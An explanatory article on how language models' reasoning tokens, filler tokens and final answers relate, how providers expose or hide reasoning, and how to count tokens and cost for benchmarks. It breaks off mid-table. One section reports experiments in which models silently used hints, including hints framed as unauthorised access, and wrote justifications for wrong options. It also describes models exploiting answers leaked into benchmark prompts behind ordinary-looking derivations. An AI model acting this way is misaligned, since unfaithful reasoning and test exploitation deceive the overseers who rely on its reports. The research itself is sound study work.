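# Reasoning tokens, filler tokens and final answers in language-model benchmarks

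## How a model writes its reasoning and its answer

A large language model reads text and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they write the reply meant for the user. The tokens of the chain of thought are reasoning tokens, whether or not the user can see them, and the tokens of the reply are answer tokens. The model produces both in the same way. The amount of reasoning affects a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems for comparing models. It also affects the model's cost and speed.

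### From the prompt to the next token

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that each turn them into new ones. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One such run over the text so far is called a forward pass. The software then picks the next token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

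Within a layer, tokens have only one way of affecting each other. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes self-attention as the sole operation that makes tokens depend on one another. For every position in the text, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, which gives a set of weights, and then adds up the values according to those weights. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) writes the result at position *t* as

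$$\mathbf{o}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \alpha_{tj}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

where α is the weight that position *t* puts on position *j*, and **v** is the value at *j*. The sum stops at *t*, so no position can draw on text that comes after it.

The sum uses the keys and values of every earlier token, which stay the same from one pass to the next. The software therefore stores them at every layer in the KV cache, as *Beyond Speedup* (2026) sets out. A whole prompt goes through the layers in a single forward pass, according to *InfoFlow KV* (2026), and the cache then grows by one key and one value per generated token in each layer and attention head.

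A model's computation at one position can affect later text in two ways. The token it writes becomes input to the first layer at the next position. The keys and values it computes at each layer stay in the cache, where later positions read them at the same layer. A result computed in a middle layer is therefore available through the cache only from about that layer upward.

That difference matters because a model has a limited number of layers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, uses "depth" to mean how far a model can get in a single step of computation, and notes that even the best models cannot solve a complex problem in one step. Depth varies between models. *The Information* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design that runs layers more than once per token. OpenAI's chief scientist,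 Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

### One problem, three outputs

A small arithmetic problem from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the two routes. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. How many apples does it have?

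If the model has to answer at once, it must produce the number in the forward pass that follows the words "The answer is". In that pass, it has to work out 23 − 20 in earlier layers and add 6 to the result in later ones. In the example that Wei and colleagues print, the model gave 27, which is wrong.

With a chain of thought, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Until the model writes the "3", the result of the subtraction exists only as numbers inside its layers. Once written, the "3" enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so the model can use all its layers again for the addition. In a longer problem, each written step can likewise start from the results of earlier ones, so the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text.

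Now let the model produce a row of dots and then the answer. Dots of this kind are filler tokens: they stand before the answer and carry no information about the problem. Each dot is still a position with its own vectors in every layer. Those vectors can draw on the question, and the forward pass that produces the answer can read the keys and values that the dots leave behind. So there is extra room for computation. But the next input is a dot whatever the model has worked out so far, and nothing travels back to the bottom of the stack. If the tester puts 300 dots in the prompt, they all go through the layers together in a single pass, whereas 300 reasoning tokens take 300 passes, one after the other. For the apples, where the addition waits on the subtraction, extra positions side by side do not make the sequence any shorter. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*,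 make the general point that steps which depend on the results of earlier written steps do not fit the parallel structure of filler. (There are formal limits too, which depend on the type of task.)

The position of filler tokens also matters. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that filler at the start of a prompt should do nothing, since tokens cannot draw on later text. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested this on several kinds of short question in *Reading Between the Dots* and found no gain from filler placed before the question.

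Whether dots help in practice has varied with the model. Wei and colleagues used them as a control to test whether a chain of thought works merely by giving the model more tokens to compute with. They prompted two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM, to print one dot for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with immediate answers. In another control, the models wrote their reasoning after the answer. This did no better, as expected, because text written after the answer cannot affect it.

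Newer models behave differently. The best side-by-side figures come from Greenblatt (2025), *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, which tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The model got 45% right when it answered immediately, 51% with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler between the problem and the answer, and 90.6% with 12,000 reasoning tokens. The gain from filler is well beyond chance, since the same model attempted the same problems both times, but it is only about an eighth of the gain from reasoning. Greenblatt ran the reasoning condition to check the answer key, so it was not carefully matched to the other two, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

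Brauer and colleagues examined the internal states of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, under all three conditions. They gave it small systems of equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, with the question "what is 3da − 79?". Solving this one requires calculating 102, 81 and 243 from the given 51 to reach 164. For every layer and position, the researchers converted the model's internal vector into the token it was closest to producing, and recorded where the intermediate values appeared across 500 examples per condition. With no filler, the values appeared at the answer position, the early ones in lower layers and the final one near the top. With 25 dots, the same values appeared in the same order of depth but were spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. On this task, at least, the dots seem to spread the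 model's ordinary single pass over more positions rather than act as a silent version of the written derivation. Filler still raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these equations from 31% to 61%.

### From worked examples to reasoning models

The practice of having a model write down intermediate results is slightly older than the name "chain of thought". The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits Nye and colleagues with earlier work on "scratchpads", mainly for computer programs. Wei and colleagues showed that no special training was necessary. They put eight worked examples, including the steps, before the question, and a large enough model copied the pattern. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. The method helped only in models of around 100 billion parameters, since smaller ones wrote fluent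 but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered immediately. It helped little or not at all on problems that need a single step. Later in 2022, other researchers found that a plain request to think step by step could replace the examples.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model trained to produce a long chain of thought before it responds. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, describes o1 as a specialised extension of chain-of-thought prompting. On the 2024 papers of the AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily as the model spent longer on its reasoning.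 OpenAI withheld the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead, so the text a user could read was no longer a reliable guide to how much the model had generated.

OpenAI said little about how the training worked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, supplied much of the detail. The paper's first model, R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the proper tags. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. During training, the responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The length of the reasoning was therefore a by-product of whatever made correct answers more frequent. Length also depended on the cap on each response, and both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised that cap from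 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that it slightly reduced performance. So a reasoning model's text can be readable partly because the model was trained to make it readable.

In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) uses "reasoning model" to mean a model that outputs an intermediate trace of this kind, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. By mid-2026 such models had become standard, and most of the leading ones had a reasoning-effort setting that raises or lowers the number of reasoning tokens they use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, from July 2026, had five or six effort levels for each model size.

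### What a benchmark score belongs to

A benchmark score is usually the share of problems that a model gets right, or an average over several such tests. To produce one, a tester puts each problem in a prompt, sends it to the model, extracts the answer from the reply and marks it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* examines the choices involved using GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Four software packages for running the test all word the prompt differently, and they also differ in temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The wording matters less than it used to for simple tests like this one. When Epoch AI ran one open model with different prompts and temperatures, it scored between 74% and 80%, a spread that can't be distinguished from noise with only 198 questions. On tasks where the model works through software tools, the choice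 of tools alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

Reasoning effort can matter more than any of these. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for that model, released in September 2026 and since replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra, on an index that combines tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work:

| Effort setting | Index score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task |
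|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |

Every row shows the same model at a different effort setting. Going from low to medium adds nine points and less than doubles the tokens, while going from high to max adds two points and more than doubles them. The statement "GPT-6 Astra scores 57" is true at only one of the five settings, and not at the default, medium. Developers tend to publish the score from the highest setting. The scores on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, for example, are for each model's highest available effort unless otherwise noted. A company that buys a model based on such a score and then runs it at the default setting will probably get worse performance.

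The effort setting can also fail to take effect. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss through the intermediary OpenRouter and found that one provider, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the effort level correctly. The model performed the same there at all three levels. Other providers capped the output below the 32,000 or more tokens that the larger gpt-oss model needs for GPQA Diamond. Readers can mistake such results for properties of the model if nobody checks the settings.

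Even with a complete record of the settings, the table does not show how much of the drop in tokens from max to low came from the reasoning and how much from the reply, because its counts cover all output. To separate the two, a tester has to know whether the reasoning or the answer can be counted, shortened or removed without affecting the other. If the reasoning is removed, it is also unclear whether filler tokens in its place would change this model's accuracy, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5 but not for PaLM. And when a newer model matches its predecessor's score with a much shorter output, the token count does not show whether it did little reasoning or did more of the work inside the forward pass, which leaves no text to count.

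## Finding out what the visible reasoning text is

People who want to count or remove a model's reasoning usually start with the text displayed above the answer. That text may be the chain of thought itself, a reasoning summary written by another model, or a status note for the user. With many current models, no such text appears by default, even when the model reasoned at length.

A model's reasoning and answer can be separate in three senses. They are separate in format if markers or response fields keep them apart, in causation if the answer would stay the same with different reasoning or none, and in content if the answer does not follow from what the reasoning text states. Current reasoning models nearly always separate the two in format, but they write both in one sequence, so the reasoning can still affect the answer. Even when it does, the answer can differ from the one the reasoning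 text reaches.

### Where each provider puts the reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 puts its reasoning between "think" tags and its answer after the closing tag. The provider's software splits the output at such markers and returns the parts in named fields through the API, the interface that programs use to send requests to the model.

OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models gives the response to a question about the capital of France. This is a shortened version with notes added:

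```
[
  { "type": "reasoning",        // stands for the hidden reasoning tokens
    "summary": [                // filled only if the request asks for it
      { "type": "summary_text",
        "text": "... the capital of France is Paris. It's a well-known fact ..." } ] },

  { "type": "message",          // the reply meant for the user
    "content": [
      { "type": "output_text",
        "text": "The capital of France is Paris." } ] }
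]
```

The summary is in the first person and reads like a train of thought, so readers can easily mistake it for the reasoning tokens. It mentions the idea of adding a touch of the city's charm to the reply, but the reply doesn't do this. A reader cannot tell whether the model dropped the idea or the summary inaccurately describes the reasoning.

OpenAI never returns the raw reasoning tokens. A setting called `reasoning.context` controls which reasoning the model can use in later turns of a conversation. The GPT-5.6 models can by default use the reasoning from all earlier turns, while older models use only the reasoning from the current turn. The response includes the mode that applied. Between turns, the reasoning is either kept on OpenAI's servers or sent back by the user's program as an encrypted copy, and the user can't read it in either case. From GPT-6.2 on, the API drops a piece of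 reasoning if the tester has edited anything that came before it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 can also write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning. For long tasks with tools, OpenAI recommends labelling these messages "commentary" and the completed reply "final_answer". If a tester's software drops the labels when it sends the conversation history back to the model, a remark about the next step can be mistaken for the final answer.

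Anthropic's *Thinking* describes Claude's responses as containing a block of type `thinking` followed by a block of type `text`. The thinking block has a `signature` field, which holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and a `thinking` field, which holds a summary or nothing. On Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and the other recent models, the `thinking` field is empty unless the request sets `display` to "summarized". A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but Anthropic moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

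When the user's program sends an empty thinking block back in the next turn, Anthropic's server decrypts the signature and rebuilds the original reasoning from it. The server ignores any text typed into the empty field, so a tester can't change Claude's reasoning that way. Most recent Claude models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, while older ones keep only the current turn's.

Some recent Claude models can also write short progress updates between tool calls about what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes these updates as notes for the person watching, not as reasoning, but they arrive in their own thinking blocks. With `display` set to "summarized", nothing distinguishes them from summaries of the reasoning.

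Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the models up to Gemini 3.5, describes a similar pattern. Each stretch of reasoning becomes a `thought` step with an encrypted `signature` and an optional `summary`. By default the user gets only the final output, and a request has to set `thinking_summaries` to "auto" to include summaries. Google's server can store the reasoning between turns, but a program that manages the conversation itself must send every thought step back unchanged. This applies to Google's newer interface. The older one, `generateContent`, has no dedicated thought blocks, and the signature can be attached to any part of the response, including the end of the answer.

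DeepSeek returns the chain of thought itself in a field called `reasoning_content`, next to the `content` field that holds the answer. Its rule on whether programs should send that reasoning back on the next turn has changed more than once. At first, the API returned an error if a program sent it back. In a later version, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the rule depended on whether the model had called a tool. In the newest version, DeepSeek's *思考模式* (Chinese for "thinking mode"), it depends on whether the request offers the model any tools. If it does, the program must send back all the earlier reasoning or the API returns an error. If it doesn't, the API ignores any reasoning it receives. So two runs of the same multi-turn benchmark can differ in what the model reads just because one of them offered a tool that the model never called.

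With open-weight models, whoever runs the server makes these choices. Such a model comes with a chat template, which turns a list of messages into the marked-up text the model expects. The template for Alibaba's Qwen3 models has a switch called `enable_thinking`. The serving software then has to recognise the markers in the model's output and split the text. LightLLM is one such program, and its *思考解析(Reasoning Parser)* lists separate parsers for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss. According to the same source, the reasoning goes into `reasoning_content` by default, but the software merges it into `content` with the answer if the operator sets `separate_reasoning` to false. The model writes the same tokens either way, but a marking script that takes the first number or letter in `content` may pick up an intermediate result from the merged text. Mistral also puts the reasoning inside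 `message.content`, but as a separate chunk.

| Model | Reasoning text the user gets | Field | Kept in the next turn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 family | None by default, summary on request | `summary`, in the `reasoning` item | Yes by default, if the request includes or links to the earlier response |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None by default, summary on request | `thinking`, in the `thinking` block | Yes, if the program sends the blocks back unchanged |
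| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None by default, summary on request | `summary`, in the `thought` step | Yes, through Google's server or by resending the steps |
| DeepSeek's current models | The chain of thought | `reasoning_content` | Only if the request offers tools |
| Qwen3 on a LightLLM server | The chain of thought | `reasoning_content`, or `content` if merged | Depends on the template and on what the program sends back |

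The companies say little about why they hide the reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it mentioned user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. In its current guide, OpenAI says it removes reasoning when a user switches to another model family, partly as a safeguard against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic writes that summaries give the full benefit of reasoning "while preventing misuse", but doesn't say what misuse it means. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to write out their reasoning in the reply, in which case the API returns the refusal category "reasoning_extraction". Google gives no reason on its page. Preventing distillation could well be a motive for all three, since a full chain of thought would show a competitor's model how to reach the answer, but only OpenAI mentions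 distillation in its documentation.

Outsiders cannot edit or cut the reasoning of the leading closed models, so experiments on how the answer depends on the reasoning mostly use open-weight models, some of them small.

### Editing the reasoning to see if the answer changes

A direct test of whether the reasoning affects the answer is to edit the reasoning and let the model answer from the edited version. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, using six open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from which they used 88 questions about global facts. They edited the conclusions of complete thinking blocks to favour a different option, either by adding a sentence stating that this option was correct or by having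 GPT-4o mini write a coherent justification for it. The model then answered, either immediately or after writing an explanation in its reply.

Averaged over both kinds of edit and both ways of answering, the final answer matched the edited conclusion this often for the three largest models:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU global facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 41% | 82% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | 30% | 50% |
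| QwQ-32B | 20% | 13% |

Skywork-OR1 is the distilled DeepSeek model after additional reinforcement learning, so the top two rows suggest that this training made the answer less responsive to the edited conclusion, though they compare only one pair of models. A model can also score a low percentage in this table while using its thinking block, because the edit changes only the end of the reasoning and the rest still argues for the original option. A model that follows that long argument instead of the sentence contradicting it counts as inconsistent here. The difference between the two edits is consistent with this. On GPQA Diamond, with an explanation in the reply, the distilled 32B model adopted the bare assertion 17% of the time and the justified conclusion 43% of the time.

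The comparison between immediate and explained answers is easier to interpret because the thinking block is identical in both. On GPQA Diamond, four of the six models gave a different final answer about 30% of the time when they could write an explanation first. On the MMLU questions, the distilled 32B model changed its answer only about 5% of the time. So the text after the thinking block can also help determine the answer, at least on hard questions and when the reasoning contradicts itself.

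One question asked what percentage of people in Tunisia fell into some category, with 24%, 39%, 54% and 69% as options. The edited thinking block ended on option B, 39%. When QwQ had to answer immediately, it answered B and then explained that the other three figures did not fit the data. When it could explain first, it wrote that 39% or more did not fit the data, and answered A, 24%. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

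Xiong and colleagues also inserted false steps in the middle of the reasoning. For example, a step might restate the answer options with their letters shifted by one, so that a model that accepted the step should choose a different letter. They counted a response as faithful if the model either corrected the step and kept its conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. On GPQA Diamond, the six models' average rates of faithful responses ranged from 46% to 58%. Rates were higher when the inserted step was worded as a second look at the problem than when it continued the argument. For the distilled 32B model and the shifted letters, they were 63% and 46%. A step in the visible reasoning can therefore fail to affect the conclusion as expected, and a grader who finds an error in the reasoning can't assume that it caused a wrong answer.

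### Cutting the reasoning short

Another approach is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and ask for an answer. If that answer matches the final one, the remaining tokens did not change it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined this with two other measurements on DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss model. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to predict the final answer from the reasoning so far. They also gave the partial text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the text indicated a final answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer long before the text indicates one, the internal vectors contain information about the answer that the text does not yet show. The paper calls such reasoning "performative".

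The result depended on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU, which is mostly recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader needed much more of it to become accurate. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe began with at least 90% confidence in one option and never fell below that. On GPQA Diamond, all three measures began near chance and rose gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning, where a gap of zero means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so on hard questions its text followed its internal state less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did.

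One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe was more than 90% confident in the final option as soon as the prompt ended, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Another question was about the output of a line of Python code. The probe at first favoured the answer that is correct for Python 2. At step 38 the model mentioned a difference in Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Across DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, such corrections and reconsiderations were about half as frequent per step where the probe was confident throughout. They therefore seem to reflect real uncertainty more often than not, although the study did not find that either the text or the model's internal state consistently changed first.

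The probe's accuracy early in the reasoning also depended on model size. It was lower in smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model can therefore need written steps to answer a benchmark question that a large model answers with hardly any.

The study also estimated how much of the reasoning could be cut. On MMLU, stopping generation once the probe reached 95% confidence and using its prediction as the answer preserved 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also preserved 97% of accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on questions where reasoning was necessary, much of it came after the answer had more or less settled. Reasoning is not dispensable in general, as Claude Opus 4.5's results on competition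 problems showed.

A probe can show that information about the answer is present without showing that the model has settled on that answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the final answer from the candidate that the model is about to name next, since a probe could pick up either. Its puzzles give every candidate the same role in the prompt, so that no surface feature reveals the answer. At the end of the prompt, before any written steps, a probe for the final answer scored 0.178, against a chance level of 0.180. According to the paper, this doesn't prove that the written steps are necessary. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that must choose between acting and abstaining, notes that a probe at the end of the reasoning may simply read off what the text has already stated. In its own test, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored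 only 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as a prediction from the text alone, and reached 0.976 at the end.

The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* avoid part of the problem, because the model itself produces an answer from the shortened text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that an early internal state can affect the outcome. A probe could predict with high confidence whether a reasoning model would call a tool, before generation and, in some cases, before the first reasoning token. When the researchers shifted the model's internal vectors along the direction the probe had found, the behaviour reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning text often included a justification for the new choice.

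These studies don't really contradict each other, because recall questions and tool choices need little working out compared with a deduction puzzle. How the reasoning affects the answer depends on the model and the set of questions, so a benchmark tester can't infer it from how the text looks or from a result on another test.

### What the reasoning leaves out

Even reasoning that affects the answer may omit something else that affected it more. In April 2025, Anthropic published an experiment testing this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which both displayed their full reasoning at the time. The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were mild, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or made-up metadata containing an answer. Others told the model it had gained unauthorised access to a system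 and could see the answer there. Some hints pointed to the correct option and others to a wrong one. Where the evidence showed that a model had used a hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. On the prompts involving unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

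Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on harder mathematics and coding problems, to test whether relying more on its reasoning would make that reasoning more complete. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the training rewarded wrong answers that agreed with a hint. The model learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. It often argued for the wrong option instead. This is less surprising given that such training, like DeepSeek-R1's, does not reward the content of the reasoning, and so does not push the text towards a complete account of where the answer came from. DeepSeek had tried using the intermediate steps as well but, as Raschka notes, found that this did not help.

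The percentages apply to two models from early 2025 and to questions that they could often answer without much reasoning. Anthropic points out that on harder tasks a model may have to write down what it relies on. The figures are also hard to update. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. The rate also varies a great deal with the model that judges whether a text mentions the hint. For current GPT, Claude and Gemini models, outsiders can read only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave out a mention of the hint.

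If a benchmark prompt accidentally contains the answer, perhaps in a file name or in the code that grades the task, a model can use it and then write an ordinary-looking derivation. A tester who only reads the reasoning would miss many of these leaks. A better check is to remove the suspected clue and run the question again.

### Classifying the text on the screen

A tester can settle most cases with the following steps, starting from the API response. A chat window may rename or merge the fields.

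1. **Note the model, the provider and the display setting.** The same open-weight model can return its reasoning in a separate field on one server and inside the answer on another.

2. **If the reasoning field is empty, find out whether the model reasoned.** An empty `thinking` field with a signature means that Claude's reasoning exists but the API has withheld it. If there is no thinking block at all, Claude may have skipped the reasoning because the request was simple. A signature proves less with Gemini, which sends one even after minimal reasoning. There, and with OpenAI's models, the tester has to look at the count of reasoning tokens in the usage data.

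3. **If the field contains text from a current GPT, Claude or Gemini model, treat it as a summary.** Its length is not the length of the reasoning, and editing it does not edit the reasoning. If a Claude model was using tools, the text may also be a progress update. The `display` value "updates", still in beta, leaves the reasoning blocks empty and fills only the progress updates, which makes them easy to identify.

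4. **If the text comes from DeepSeek's API or from a server that the tester runs, it is normally the chain of thought.** If it comes through an intermediary, compare its length with the reported number of reasoning tokens. A much shorter text is a summary or an incomplete copy.

5. **If the steps are in the answer field, look for thinking markers around them.** Markers mean that the serving software has failed to split the output. Software that merges the two on purpose may leave no markers, so check that setting too. Otherwise the steps are answer tokens, even if they read like reasoning. They can still affect the final answer if they come before it, as the explanations in Xiong and colleagues' test did.

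6. **If the text is the chain of thought, test whether the answer depends on it.** Take a sample of the benchmark's own questions, cut the reasoning at several points, such as at the start and after each quarter, and make the model answer from there. Where the answer is the same from the first cut on, the reasoning was not needed for that question. Where it changes, the cuts on either side show roughly which stretch of reasoning made the difference.

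## Counting reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately

To measure the length of a model's reasoning, a tester should use the usage figures that the API returns with each response rather than the text on the screen, because the figures include hidden reasoning tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report reasoning tokens separately, but the field named "output" includes them in some of these APIs and not in others.

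### Reading the usage figures

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives this example, with notes added here:

```
"usage": {
  "input_tokens": 75,           // the prompt
  "output_tokens": 1186,        // everything the model generated
  "output_tokens_details": {
    "reasoning_tokens": 1024    // part of the 1,186
  },
  "total_tokens": 1261          // 75 + 1,186
}
```

Subtracting the reasoning tokens from the output leaves 162 tokens, mostly the answer. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the same arrangement for Claude, with an example in which 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning and the other 36 are not. A program that streams the response receives this breakdown only at the end, so it misses the breakdown if it stops reading early.

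Google reports the two counts separately. Its *Gemini 생각* (Korean for "Gemini thinking") gives an example with 62 input tokens, 171 output tokens and 297 thought tokens, for a total of 530. The output count excludes the thought tokens, so the model generated 468 tokens in all.

| Interface | Reasoning tokens | Output tokens | Does "output" include reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses | `reasoning_tokens` | `output_tokens` | Yes |
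| Anthropic | `thinking_tokens` | `output_tokens` | Yes |
| Google, Interactions | `total_thought_tokens` | `total_output_tokens` | No |
| Google, `generateContent` | `thoughts_token_count` | `candidates_token_count` | No |

Software between the tester and the provider can pass on this difference without the tester noticing. For example, LangChain4j is a Java library that gives many models a common interface. Its standard output count for Gemini excludes reasoning tokens, which have a separate method, according to LangChain4j's *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*.

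For OpenAI's models, subtracting reasoning tokens from total output tokens can give a number somewhat larger than the answer's token count. OpenAI warns that some models, including GPT-5, generate formatting tokens that mark off the parts of a response. These tokens do not appear in the text, their number varies, and the usage figures may not list them. In tasks with tools, the remainder also includes the tool calls. To count the answer alone, a tester can run its text through the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* notes that models can split the same text differently, so token counts from different model families are not exactly comparable.

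Some companies that host open-weight models report reasoning tokens separately, while others report only a total. An example from the hosting company Baseten shows 245 completion tokens, 198 of them reasoning tokens. Google Cloud's sample response for DeepSeek V3.1 gives only a total of 1,525. DeepSeek's own API probably reports reasoning tokens separately, since a client library's code on Docs.rs has an optional field for them. If a host gives only the total but returns the chain of thought, the tester can count the reasoning tokens with the model's tokenizer.

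### Why a summary gives the wrong length

The length of a reasoning summary is a poor measure of the length of the reasoning. OpenAI's `summary` setting can be "concise" or "detailed", depending on the model, so the same reasoning can produce a short summary or a long one. Gemini may return no summary when the request is simple. Google notes that its thinking levels and budgets apply only to the raw thoughts, not to the summaries.

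The error can go in either direction. A summary of a long derivation leaves most of it out, but OpenAI's summary for the question about the capital of France is more than 70 words long, and the reasoning it summarizes may well have been shorter. So a tester can't correct for the error by multiplying the summary's length by a fixed factor.

Providers also charge for the full reasoning, whatever they display. Anthropic charges the same for a response whether the user receives a summary of the reasoning or an empty field, and *Understand and count tokens* states that Google bases its price on the full thoughts.

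### A worked example

Suppose two models answer the same question correctly, and both cost $10 per million output tokens, for reasoning and answer tokens alike. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | 4,000 | 400 |
| Answer tokens | 60 | 600 |
| Length seen | 60 | 600 |
| Length generated | 4,060 | 1,000 |
| Output cost per question | $0.0406 | $0.0100 |
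| Output cost per 1,000 questions | $40.60 | $10.00 |

Counting both reasoning and answer tokens, A generated about four times as many tokens as B and, at the same price per token, cost about four times as much. A user who sees only the answers would miss this, because B's answers are ten times as long as A's. A would be cheaper only if its price per token were less than about a quarter of B's.

Counting reasoning summaries would not correct the ranking. If A's summary had 200 tokens and B's had 100, the visible text would be 260 tokens for A and 700 for B. Comparing the usage figures without checking what they count would not correct it either. If A ran on Google's API and B on OpenAI's, the fields named "output" would show 60 tokens for A and 1,000 for B, so B would appear to use almost 17 times as many tokens as A.

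The gap in cost can grow over a conversation. When a Claude model keeps its earlier reasoning, Anthropic charges for it again as input in each later turn. If A were such a model, its 4,000 reasoning tokens would add to the cost of the second question as well as the first.

### When the reasoning uses up the output limit

A request can set a maximum number of output tokens, which usually covers both the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI's limit also covers formatting tokens. DeepSeek's *Reasoning Model* says that the API limit for the older deepseek-reasoner model included the chain of thought, with a default of 32,000 tokens and a maximum of 64,000.

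The model writes its reasoning first, so the answer can use only the tokens that remain under the limit. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, model A would finish its reasoning and have no room for an answer. With 4,030, it would get halfway through the answer. Model B would finish comfortably under either limit. The user report *Gemini-3-flash-preview* describes a real case in which a limit of 2,048 tokens left about 80 tokens of content for a transcription task.

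A low token limit does not necessarily make a model reason more briefly. Google describes its limit as a hard cutoff that does not make the model shorten its reasoning to fit. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the output is incomplete or empty, and the user pays for the reasoning anyway.

If the reply is empty, the grader has no answer to extract and the question counts as wrong. If the reply stops partway through a calculation, the grader may take an intermediate result for the answer. These are invented log entries for four questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens:

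| Question | Reasoning tokens | Answer tokens | Status | Answer the grader found | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,910 | 58 | completed | 42 | right |
| 2 | 3,350 | 61 | completed | 17 | wrong |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0 | incomplete | none | wrong |
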